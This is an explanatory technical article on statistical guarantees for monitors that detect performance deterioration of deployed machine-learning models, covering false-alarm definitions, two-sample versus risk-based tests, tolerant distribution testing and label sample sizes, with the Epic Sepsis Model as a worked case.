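# Statistical guarantees for monitors of deployed AI models: false alarms under harmless shift and the data needed to detect deterioration

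## What a deployment monitor decides and what a guarantee can promise

A deployment monitor is a statistical procedure that tracks a machine-learning model in use and raises an alarm when the model's performance has worsened. The model stays fixed while the monitor runs. Its developers have kept a reference sample of cases from before launch, each with its correct answer. Many papers call this a calibration or holdout sample. It shows how often the model erred under conditions the developers found acceptable. After launch, the model receives a stream of new cases, whose correct answers, or labels, may arrive at once, weeks later, for only a few cases, or never. The monitor uses the reference sample and the stream to decide repeatedly whether to raise an alarm.

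A false alarm can lead operators to withdraw or retrain a model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) give the expense of doing so as the reason for a formal limit on false alarms in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A missed deterioration usually does more harm, because the model keeps making extra errors until somebody notices in another way.

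That can take years. Epic Systems, a vendor of health-record software, released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade outlet Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, while alerting on 18% of all hospitalizations. Its area under the curve, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Epic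 had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and it disputed the study, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich). Part of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. The study's co-author Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by the clinician's intervention, and he granted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on those terms. These results therefore don't show whether the model had deteriorated or had never worked as well as advertised. Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured its area under the curve at 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. By Epic's count, more than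 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

Few medical AI products come with a plan to catch such a shortfall. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

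### Risk, tolerance, and harmless and harmful shifts

A deployment monitor should track the model's risk, which is its expected loss on a given distribution of cases, R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the model, X an input, Y its correct label and ℓ the loss. If a classifier's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its risk is its error rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) require only that the loss be bounded. Without a bound, a very rare but enormous loss could dominate the risk and never appear in the sample, so we could not use any finite number of cases to determine how far the average loss might be from the risk.

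A classifier that handles 1,000 cases a day with a 10% error rate at launch makes about 100 errors a day. Its operator might decide in advance to ignore a rise of up to 5 percentage points. This tolerance would put the limit at 15%, or 150 errors a day. If the classifier later deteriorates to a 20% error rate, each day without an alarm brings about 100 more errors than a day at launch did.

If R₀ is the risk at launch, R₁ the risk in use and ε the tolerance, the monitor tests the null hypothesis R₁ ≤ R₀ + ε against the alternative R₁ > R₀ + ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a relative tolerance, R₁ ≤ (1 + ε)R₀. For this classifier a relative tolerance of 50% gives the same 15% limit, but for a model that starts at 2% error the absolute tolerance gives a limit of 7% and the relative one a limit of 3%. The operator can also set a fixed limit, such as 15% error, regardless of the error at launch.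 Dolin and colleagues recommend this form where a regulator has set a minimum standard. A fixed limit has a practical advantage because R₀ is unknown, and a monitor that compares against it must allow for the error in estimating it. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 reference cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, half of the 5-point tolerance they were testing.

A change in the data is a benign shift if it does not raise the risk beyond the tolerance, and a harmful shift, or deterioration, if it does. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) has no tolerance and counts any rise in error as deterioration, even one from 10% to 10.1%. Its claim of few false alarms under "non-deteriorating" shifts therefore covers a smaller set of shifts than it would with a 5-point tolerance.

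Shifts are usually classified by cause instead. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of routine cases and 30% of difficult ones, and that 80% of cases were routine at launch. The overall error is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. With the same model and labelling rule, the error rises to 12.5% if the routine share falls to 70%, and the shift is benign. If the share falls to 40%, the error reaches 20% and the shift is harmful.

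Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input, as when a new clinical guideline changes which patients count as sick. If the guideline reverses the correct label for 4% of the classifier's cases, all previously classified correctly, the error rate rises from 10% to 14%, which is within the limit. If it reverses 10%, the error rate rises to 20%. The inputs don't change in either case, so a monitor that sees only inputs can't detect the shift.

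Another kind of shift is label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu. Podkopaev and Ramdas show a case in which one class drops from 70% of the data to 30% and a good classifier stays good, because the two classes lie far apart. They argue that, for raising alarms, whether a shift is benign or harmful matters more than whether it is covariate or label shift. The arithmetic above supports this, because an operator who knows only the kind of shift cannot tell whether to act.

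Real shifts are rarely clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Piatek reported in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that when COVID-19 reached the United States, daily alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals, although the hospitals had emptied 35% of their beds. Singh suggested that the remaining patients were sicker, in which case many of the extra alerts may have been right, and that the model may also have become less accurate on an unfamiliar mix of patients. A count of alerts cannot separate these two effects. Nurses at Michigan Medicine found the number of alerts unmanageable, and the hospital paused them.

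### Three promises about false alarms

The claim that a monitor "controls false alarms" may mean any of three guarantees, which differ greatly in practice.

A false-positive rate is the probability that one test on one batch raises an alarm when nothing harmful has happened. Nguyen and colleagues choose a level α for their monitor, so that each batch of data like the reference sample has a probability α of triggering an alarm. Suppose the operator of the classifier tests each day's 1,000 cases at α = 5%. A year of harmless data would then produce about 18 false alarms on average (365 × 0.05). If the daily tests are independent, the first false alarm arrives after 20 days on average, the chance of at least one within two weeks is slightly better than even, and the probability of a whole year without one is below one in 100 million. These false alarms are consistent with the guarantee, which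 applies to each daily test rather than to the year as a whole.

The lifetime false-alarm probability is the chance that a continuously running monitor ever raises an alarm when no harmful shift occurs. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times at once to prove that P(T < ∞) ≤ δ for every harmless stream, where T is the time of the alarm and T = ∞ means that none ever comes. With δ = 5%, an operator who runs 100 such monitors on 100 harmless streams should expect at most five ever to raise an alarm, however long they run.

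The average run length, E[T], is the expected number of cases before the first false alarm. An operator who handles 1,000 cases a day and accepts one false alarm a year on average would ask for an average run length of 365,000 cases. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, Song (2026) shows that a long average run length does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because independent tests at level 1/γ take γ tests on average to raise one but are certain to raise one eventually. Such tests, run daily at level 1/365, have an 8% chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days and a 63% chance within the first year.

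An average run length also doesn't determine when false alarms occur. A monitor that raises a false alarm on day 1 with probability one half, and otherwise on day 729, also has an average run length of 365 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) describes control of the average run length as "only a mean constraint" that permits such early alarms, and adds bounds at fixed times. Some methods already provide such a bound. For the detector in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026), the probability of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A, where A is the guaranteed average run length in cases. With A = 365,000, that probability is at most 8.2% in the first 30 days (30,000 cases). The monitor described above would violate this bound because it has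 a 50% chance of a false alarm on day 1.

| Promise, applied to the classifier | Average wait for the first false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 5% per daily batch, independent days | 20 days | practically certain |
| Average run length of 365,000 cases, from independent daily tests at 1/365 | 365 days | 63% |
| Lifetime false-alarm probability of 5% | infinite | at most 5% |

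The average wait in the last row is infinite because at least 95% of monitors never raise a false alarm. A lifetime guarantee therefore meets any requirement on average run length, but meeting such a requirement, however strict, is not enough to establish a lifetime guarantee.

The stricter guarantee slows detection. In the experiments of *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), detectors with a lifetime guarantee took significantly longer to detect a change than detectors with only a guaranteed run length, because they needed stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In the problem Saha and Ramdas study, a lifetime guarantee makes the expected detection delay infinite. But they allow the state after the change to be a legitimate no-change state as well, so with high probability the detector must never raise an alarm on a stream that was in that state from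 the start. Their argument does not apply to the classifier, because an error rate of 20% exceeds the limit whenever it occurs, and the monitor is never required to withhold an alarm for it.

The choice of guarantee seems to depend mainly on what follows an alarm. If an alarm triggers a single drastic step, such as withdrawing a model from clinical use, the natural choice is a limit on the lifetime probability of a false alarm. A team that already investigates alarms every week can accept a guarantee on the average run length, which allows faster detection. Song also lists the probability of a false alarm by a fixed date, which suits a model with a planned replacement. For example, testing daily at a significance level of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%, keeps the chance of any false alarm in the first year to at most 5%.

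The term "false alarm rate" has different meanings in different papers. *E-detectors* (2022) defines it as the reciprocal of the average run length, while Podkopaev and Ramdas use it for the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### What a guarantee has to specify

A false-positive rate can be interpreted only if its null hypothesis is known. Dolin and colleagues separate two hypotheses that are easy to confuse, "the data have not changed" and "performance has not fallen by more than the tolerance". A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate under the first hypothesis may still raise an alarm at every harmless shift. The simplest guarantee of Nguyen and colleagues also assumes unchanged data. Their claim that the monitor avoids false alarms under harmless shifts is separate and needs further assumptions.

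Many theorems also assume that cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and a thousand unrelated patients in random order come reasonably close. The Epic model, though, computed a score for each patient every 15 minutes. A thousand consecutive scores from a few wards are not exchangeable, because neighbouring scores resemble each other and shuffling them would destroy a visible pattern. Dolin and colleagues call the assumption fragile in healthcare, where cases are correlated through time, site and treatment. Podkopaev and Ramdas can drop the requirement that all cases after launch share one distribution, provided the cases are independent, but the hypothesis then concerns the running risk, which is the risk averaged over all cases since monitoring began.

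A guarantee also depends on the supply of labels, and methods that need fewer labels generally have to assume more. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs true labels for at least some cases, though these may arrive late and in batches. Zhang and colleagues use a few true labels in every round and machine-made labels for the rest, and their limit on false alarms holds however bad the machine-made labels are. Nguyen and colleagues use no labels after launch, but their theory assumes two classes and an unchanged labelling rule, so it does not cover concept shift.

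Limits on false alarms are easy to meet by themselves, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets all of them. A useful monitor also needs a high probability of raising an alarm when a harmful shift has occurred. This probability is called its power, and it depends on the shift, so it has to be stated for a particular one. If the classifier's monitor would detect a deterioration to 20% nine times out of ten, it has 90% power against that alternative. Its power against a deterioration to 17%, which is also over the limit, could be much lower. The central proposition of Podkopaev and Ramdas limits only false alarms, and their evidence on power comes from experiments.

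A complete guarantee for the classifier might assume that cases are independent and that every label arrives the same day. Under those assumptions, if the error rate never exceeds 15%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, and if the error rate jumps to 20%, the monitor raises an alarm within n cases with probability at least 90%. The monitor's sample complexity is the smallest n for which it can meet both conditions. Collecting that many labelled cases may take a day or two at 1,000 a day, but would take fifty times as long at 20 a day.

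## Choosing what to test: any change in the data or a rise in error

Before working out how many cases a monitor needs, the designer has to choose whether its null hypothesis is that the data have not changed or that the model's risk is within the tolerance. Testing for unchanged data is attractive because it needs no labels, but a monitor that does this is supposed to raise an alarm at harmless shifts too.

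### How tests for any change work

A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several of these tests as monitors for image classifiers.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes one number per case, such as the model's score. For every value z, it compares the fractions of the two samples that are at or below z, and its statistic is the largest difference between them. When each case has K features, Rabanser and colleagues run one KS test per feature and raise an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K. Dividing by K, the Bonferroni correction, accounts for running K tests.

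The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test handles all the features at once. It uses a kernel κ, a function that gives each pair of cases a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. With x and x′ for different reference cases and y and y′ for different new ones, the statistic is

MMD² = mean κ(x, x′) + mean κ(y, y′) − 2 · mean κ(x, y).

If the distributions are equal, a new case resembles a reference case as much as it resembles another new case, and the value is close to zero. To find a p-value, the test shuffles the cases between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples give a value at least as large as the original. The computation grows quickly with sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped using the test beyond 1,000 new cases.

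A classifier test trains a second model, the domain classifier, on half of the data to tell reference cases from new ones. It then checks whether the classifier is right more than 50% of the time on the other half.

The best overall method in these experiments was a set of KS tests on the monitored classifier's output probabilities. It detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 new cases, 70% with 1,000, and 79% with 10,000.

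### Why benign shifts trigger them

A classifier errs on 5% of routine cases and 30% of difficult ones. If the routine share falls from 80% to 78%, the error rate rises from 10% to 10.5%, far below the 15% limit. The table gives the probability of an alarm from two tests at the 5% level. The first checks whether the routine share is still 80%, using a reference sample large enough to treat that figure as exact. The second checks whether the error rate exceeds 15%, which requires labels.

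| New cases | Alarm from the test for a changed routine share | Alarm from the test for error above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 36% | under 1% |
| 5,000 | 94% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | under 1% |

The random variation in the observed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the true difference stays at 2 points. The same happens with a KS test on a score that perfectly separates routine from difficult cases. With n cases in each sample, the test's 5% threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which falls to 0.02 at around 9,200 cases. Therefore, any two-sample test that can detect every kind of change given enough data will also raise an alarm under every fixed benign shift, with a probability that tends to one as n grows.

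A stricter significance level only delays the problem. In the first test in the table, the chance of an alarm reaches 50% at about 1,500 cases when α is 5%, and at about 4,300 when α is 0.1%. These alarms are also correct as detections of change, because the data did change.

Rabanser and colleagues found that tests for any change in the data can flag shifts that do not harm a classifier. One example was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets researchers treat as draws from one distribution. The tests flagged a shift between the two sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test comparing the sixes in the two sets gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference did not harm the classifier. The tests also flagged a shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, when the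 reference sample showed the objects from angles of 0° to 175° and the new sample showed them from 180° to 355°. The classifier remained as accurate as before.

Operators of large data pipelines have the same complaint. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report that earlier work compared each new portion of data with a rolling sample of past data and got too many false alerts. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticize label-free shift detectors in general.

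Podkopaev and Ramdas construct two much larger shifts that they regard as benign. In their covariate shift, the inputs are at first spread evenly over a square and then concentrate towards one corner. Apart from some noise, the correct label depends on whether a point lies within a fixed distance of that corner, and this rule does not change. They note that a model that separates the classes well before the shift will also do so afterwards. Their label shift is the fall from 70% to 30% described earlier, with class centres four standard deviations apart. The best classifier for the original mix errs on about 2.1% of cases before this shift and 3.0% after it. A test for any change would need only a few dozen cases to detect this shift.

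Podkopaev and Ramdas ran such tests on a related simulation, in which the classes overlap, rather than on these two examples. The tests were conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence that a stream is not exchangeable. The classifier's error at launch is 12.7%. In one stream, the share of class 1 climbs from 10% to 45% in small steps over 600 cases, and the error averages 13.4%. In another it climbs from 50% to 85%, and the error averages 24.0%. The martingales behaved similarly on both streams, even though their scores used the correct labels and fell when the classifier did badly. This is probably because the error rises by the same 9 points within each stream, and a test of exchangeability compares the cases in a stream only with one another, not with the error at launch. For the same reason, the martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was already present at the first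 case.

### Tolerating small changes in distribution

An operator could keep testing the distribution but ignore small changes. That requires a measure of size, and the usual one is the total variation distance. For two distributions p and q over k categories,

TV(p, q) = max over sets S of (p(S) − q(S)) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The fall in the routine share from 80% to 78% gives a distance of 0.02. The best possible domain classifier, shown equal numbers of cases from p and q, is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or 51% in this example.

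Exact identity testing means distinguishing p = q from TV(p, q) ≥ ε₂, where the tester knows q and sees only samples from p. Tolerant testing means distinguishing TV(p, q) ≤ ε₁ from TV(p, q) ≥ ε₂. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that the necessary number of cases is, up to a constant factor, at least

√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) · max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}.

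Their own algorithm achieves this with k in place of k/log k, provided ε₁ is below some constant fraction of ε₂. Both extremes were already known. When ε₁ = 0, only the first term remains, so exact testing at a fixed ε₂ needs on the order of √k cases. Valiant and Valiant proved in 2010 and 2011 that on the order of k/log k cases are necessary and sufficient when ε₁ is half of ε₂.

A patient record with twenty yes-or-no fields has about a million possible combinations of values (k = 1,000,000). If the distances are held fixed and constant factors are ignored, exact testing requires about 1,000 cases and tolerant testing about 72,000.

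Tolerating small shifts takes much more data because, with far fewer cases than categories, most categories turn up once or never, and nearly all the evidence lies in repeats. If the reference distribution is uniform over a million categories, two random cases match with probability one in a million. Suppose half of the categories vanish and the other half double in frequency. The distance is 0.5, and the probability of a match rises to two in a million. Now suppose instead that a single category grows to 0.1% of all cases at the expense of the rest. The distance is only about 0.001, but the probability of a match is again about two in a million. A test that only counts repeats can't separate these two shifts. The algorithm of Canonne and colleagues scales down the contribution of any category that has changed a lot, which helps with shifts like the second. Their lower bound shows that no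 algorithm can completely avoid the need for extra data.

Up to constants, a test can tolerate a distance ε₁ as large as the smaller of 1/√k and ε₂/k^(1/4) without needing more cases than exact testing. With a million categories and ε₂ = 0.1, that is a distance of about 0.001, one twentieth of the distance in the 78% example.

A monitor usually has only a sample from the reference distribution, not the distribution itself. Exact testing then needs on the order of k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3) cases whenever this exceeds √k/ε₂². With a million categories and fixed distances, the factor that depends on k rises from 1,000 to 10,000, while the term for tolerance does not change.

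### From distance to risk

Tolerance for distance does give a guarantee about risk. Write p(z) and q(z) for the probabilities of an input together with its correct label, z = (x, y), at launch and in use. Then

R₁ − R₀ = Σ (q(z) − p(z)) · ℓ(z).

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance, TV(p, q). The same argument works for a fall in risk, so |R₁ − R₀| ≤ TV(p, q). For a loss between 0 and B, the bound is B times the distance. If an operator tolerates a rise in error of 5 percentage points, every shift of distance 0.05 or less is therefore benign.

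The error can rise by less than the distance, and often by much less. In the label shift of Podkopaev and Ramdas with well-separated classes, the distance is 0.4 and the error rises by 0.9 percentage points. When only the mix of routine and difficult cases changes, the error rises by a quarter of the distance, because a difficult case is 25 percentage points more likely to produce an error. The error reaches the 15% limit only when the routine share falls to 60%, at a distance of 0.2. A monitor with a distance tolerance of 0.05 would treat every routine share between 60% and 75% as a reason for alarm, although all of those shifts are benign.

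The bound also depends on the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift this equals the distance between the input distributions, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. But the risk can rise by any amount under concept shift, even when the input distance is zero.

The two approaches differ even more in the amount of data they need than in their accuracy. Suppose the monitor must catch any rise in error from 10% to 20%. A shift at distance 0.1 can be enough to cause such a rise, and no smaller shift can, so a monitor based on distance has to use ε₂ = 0.1. To avoid alarms for shifts within a distance of 0.05, it also needs ε₁ = 0.05. The ratio ε₁/ε₂² is then 5, its square is 25, and with a million categories the formula gives about 1.8 million cases, which would take about five years to collect at 1,000 a day. A test of the error rate has to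 distinguish 15% from 20%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, this takes on the order of 1/0.05² = 400 labelled cases, regardless of the number of categories.

Both figures leave out constants, and 1.8 million is a worst case over reference distributions. Canonne and colleagues also give a version of their result for a particular reference distribution, which requires fewer cases if most patients fall into a few categories. Even so, when labels are available, testing the risk directly needs much less data and addresses what the operator wants to know. Podkopaev and Ramdas base their monitor on this principle.

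### The case for testing any change

The obvious argument for a two-sample test is that labels may be missing or late. Nguyen and colleagues study a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so a surviving patient's label is final only after those 14 days. At 1,000 cases a day, a test of the error rate would lag 14,000 cases behind the model, while a test on inputs or scores could raise an alarm on the first day.

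Monitoring the inputs can also reveal a fault before it does damage. In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer describes pipelines at Google that validate petabytes of production data every day to find changes in distribution before they affect a model's performance. Many of these changes come from ordinary software bugs, such as a text field arriving in lower case when the training data had capitals. An engineer would want to fix such a bug even if the error rate had not changed.

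A third argument is that the chosen loss may omit a harm. Suppose that 100 of the classifier's 1,000 daily patients are sick, and that at launch it misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 80 healthy patients. Later it misses 60 and wrongly flags 40. The error rate is 10% both times, so a monitor of the error rate raises no alarm, even though the classifier misses three times as many sick patients. The number of patients flagged has meanwhile halved from 160 to 80, and a two-sample test on the model's predictions would detect that within a day. An operator who had foreseen the problem could have weighted missed patients more heavily in the loss, which Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows, but the two-sample test does not require that foresight.

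Which shifts a test detects depends on the features the tester looks at. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues with feature-by-feature KS tests and MMD. When rotation, translation or zoom affected every image, both tests had a significant median p-value with 200 or more cases. When it affected 10% of the images, neither test reached significance at any sample size. The KS tests never produced a significant median for adversarial images, which are slightly altered to make a classifier err, even when every image was adversarial. Rabanser and colleagues had applied KS tests to the classifier's outputs, and with 1,000 cases the tests detected 83% of adversarial shifts. A monitor that runs KS tests feature by feature can therefore raise alarms over harmless rotations and still miss an attack, and monitoring the model's outputs seems better for detecting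 attacks.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few of the new cases after an alarm. The domain classifier selects those that look least like the reference sample, an expert labels them, and the operator checks how often the model got them wrong. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy on the new data using one label for every 100 to 1,000 cases. They concede that having an expert available to label cases on demand is a strong assumption. The labelled cases are also unrepresentative by design. If the model gets half of the most unusual 2% of cases wrong, those errors add only one percentage point to its overall error rate.

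A safer monitor would use the two-sample test to determine when to label a random sample of new cases, and a test of the error rate to determine whether to raise the alarm. After a benign shift, the operator would then label some cases instead of needlessly withdrawing the model. The monitor would still miss concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, unless the operator also labelled some cases at regular intervals.

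### Testing for adverse change only

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) presents a test, D-SOS, that falls between testing for any change in the data and testing for a rise in error. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. The user first chooses an outlier score, a number for each case that is higher when the case is worse in some relevant sense. The score might measure how unusual the input is or, if labels exist, how wrong the prediction was. The test then compares the fractions of new and reference cases that score above each of a range of thresholds.

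The statistic combines these comparisons into a weighted area under the curve. The unweighted area is the chance that a random new case scores higher than a random reference case. Kamulete's weights give high scores more influence, so a change among the most ordinary cases has little effect on the statistic. samesame's *Shift testing* documents the current software, which computes a p-value by shuffling cases between the samples, as the MMD test does, but counts only departures in the harmful direction. The software has a separate function to test for any change.

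D-SOS ignores improvements, which removes one source of unwanted alarms, but how well it identifies harm depends on the score. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) examines a related statistic that counts new cases unlike anything in the reference data. When only the mix of familiar cases changed, no individual case was an outlier, so the statistic could not detect the shift. MMD detected it but did not indicate what had changed. The fall in the routine share from 80% to 40% is this kind of shift. It doubles the classifier's error rate, even though every new patient resembles patients in the reference sample. A score based on how unusual each input is would probably miss this shift, but one based on prediction error would respond to it.

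The software's p-value also has no explicit tolerance. If the scores get even slightly worse, a large enough sample will make the result significant, as in a two-sample test. An optional Bayesian version lets the user set a threshold for the statistic and reports the evidence that the shift exceeds it. This threshold is on the scale of the weighted area, so an operator who thinks in error rates would have to work out what error rate it corresponds to. *WATCH* (2025) instead treats a shift as benign if the model's prediction sets, which list several candidate labels, still contain the correct label at the guaranteed rate.

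The reference scores for D-SOS must come from cases that the scoring model did not see in training. This condition is easy to violate, and the documentation of *bf_from_os*, an earlier function for the Bayesian version, includes a warning about it. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so if the reference scores came from training cases, even an unchanged stream would look worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that Kamulete designed the test to run once, for instance at the end of a year. An operator who repeated it every day would accumulate false alarms.

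## How many labelled cases a single test needs

A single test of the error rate counts the errors in n labelled cases and raises an alarm if the count reaches a threshold. For the classifier with a 15% limit, the operator wants to choose n and the threshold so that the false-positive rate is at most 5% when the true error rate is 15% or less, and the power is 95% when the true error rate is 20%. The calculations assume that the cases are independent and that the operator fixes n in advance and tests only once. Repeatedly checking a growing count produces more false alarms.

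### The normal approximation and the exact test

If the true error rate is p, the observed rate among n cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and for large n its distribution is close to normal. A normal variable lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, and equally often that far below it. The threshold therefore has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above 15% and 1.645 standard deviations below 20%. Both conditions fit into the gap of 5 percentage points when

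n = [1.645 × (√(0.15 × 0.85) + √(0.20 × 0.80)) / 0.05]² ≈ 620.

The test uses only the upper tail because an operator doesn't need an alarm when errors become rarer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same formula with the two-sided value of 1.96 for false positives. Using that value here would raise the requirement to about 740 labelled cases.

The exact test uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve to calculate the probability of each possible error count. With 624 labels and an alarm at 109 or more errors (17.5%), the test's two error probabilities are both just under 5%. If the classifier's error rate is still 10%, as it was at launch, the probability of a false alarm is below one in a million.

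The two methods agree here because the expected counts are large. Dolin and colleagues give a common rule that allows the approximation when the expected numbers of errors and correct answers are both at least 5. Suppose instead that the limit is 1% and the operator has 100 labels. The approximation sets the alarm at 3 errors, but a model exactly at the limit makes 3 or more errors 7.9% of the time, so the false-positive rate is too high. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports similar failures in confidence intervals for small evaluations of language models. It recommends other approximate intervals and describes the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval as too wide. But some extra width seems reasonable for a monitor that has to guarantee its false-positive rate.

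The binomial distribution also gives the test's power against any other error rate before labelling begins. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses this to predict how often a model with a given error rate will pass a test. The test with 624 labels has only 39% power if the error rate rises to 17%. Detecting a rise to 17% with 95% power would take about 3,600 labels, and detecting a rise to 15.1% with the same power would take about 1.4 million. An operator therefore has to choose the smallest rise worth catching and accept that the test will often miss smaller ones.

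When a monitor's power is low, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model has not deteriorated. With 100 labels, the exact test needs at least 22 errors to raise an alarm and has 35% power against an error rate of 20%. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) advises treating the absence of an alarm as uninformative unless the test has at least 80% power to detect the smallest relevant change. The classifier's operator would need about 340 labels to reach 80% power against a rise to 20%.

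### Hoeffding's bound

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If R̂ is the average loss over n independent cases and R is the risk, then

P(R̂ − R ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²),

and the same bound holds for falling short by t. Setting the right side to 5% gives a margin of t = √(ln 20/(2n)). The test needs one margin above 15% and another below 20%, so for a gap g it needs

n = 2 ln 20/g² ≈ 6/g².

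This comes to 2,397 labels for a gap of 5 points, and four times as many whenever the gap halves.

Hoeffding's bound requires almost four times as many labels as the exact test. A factor of about 1.7 arises because the bound has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while the variance of the classifier's errors is 0.13 to 0.16. The remaining factor of 2.2 arises because the bound's exponential formula overstates how often an average falls far from its expected value. If each case is either right or wrong, the exact test gives an equally firm guarantee with fewer labels. Hoeffding's bound is more useful for graded losses, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

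Graded losses often vary little, and variance-adaptive bounds take advantage of this. The empirical Bernstein bound that Maurer and Pontil proved in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) puts the risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, below

R̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the losses in the sample. With 1,000 cases, δ = 5% and losses that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin is 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 under Hoeffding's bound. For right-or-wrong errors at a rate of 10%, it is 3.4 points, a small gain, and the exact binomial margin is 1.7.

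The last term in the formula doesn't depend on the variance, and with 100 cases it adds 8.7 points by itself. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) warns that this term often makes the bound useless in small samples. Variance-adaptive bounds therefore help most when losses are graded and have low variance, and when there are at least several hundred cases. The newer ones that Podkopaev and Ramdas use were much tighter than Hoeffding's in their simulations, and their monitor needed fewer cases to raise an alarm.

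### Uncertainty about the risk at launch

If the limit is the risk at launch plus 5 points, rather than a fixed 15%, the operator can only estimate the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound on the launch risk and a lower confidence bound on the risk in use. Their monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than 5 points. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong, so allowing each a 2.5% chance of error keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

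Suppose the error rate rises from 10% at launch to 20% in deployment, and the operator uses Hoeffding's bound for both rates. With m reference labels, the upper bound on the launch error rate lies √(ln 40/(2m)) above the observed rate, which is 1.36 points for m = 10,000. Subtracting this and the tolerance of 5 points from the 10-point rise leaves a margin of 3.64 points for uncertainty about the deployment error rate. The test then needs ln 40/(2 × 0.0364²), or about 1,400, deployment labels. With only 1,000 reference labels, the upper bound lies 4.29 points above the observed rate, so the margin shrinks to 0.71 points and the test needs about 37,000 deployment labels. With 737 reference labels or fewer, there is no margin.

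At these sizes, the expected lower bound just reaches the limit, so the monitor would raise an alarm only about half the time. Reaching 95% power takes about 3,200 deployment labels with the larger reference sample and is impossible with the smaller one. In about one in five reference samples of 1,000 cases, a model with a 10% error rate makes at least 108 errors. The upper bound plus the tolerance is then above 20%, so even unlimited deployment labels would not reliably reveal a rise to 20%.

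Most of this difficulty comes from Hoeffding's bound. The table compares it with exact binomial bounds, also at 2.5% on each side, and with a direct test of the difference between the two observed rates. The direct test adds the variances of the two rates instead of giving each rate its own bound, but it relies on the normal approximation.

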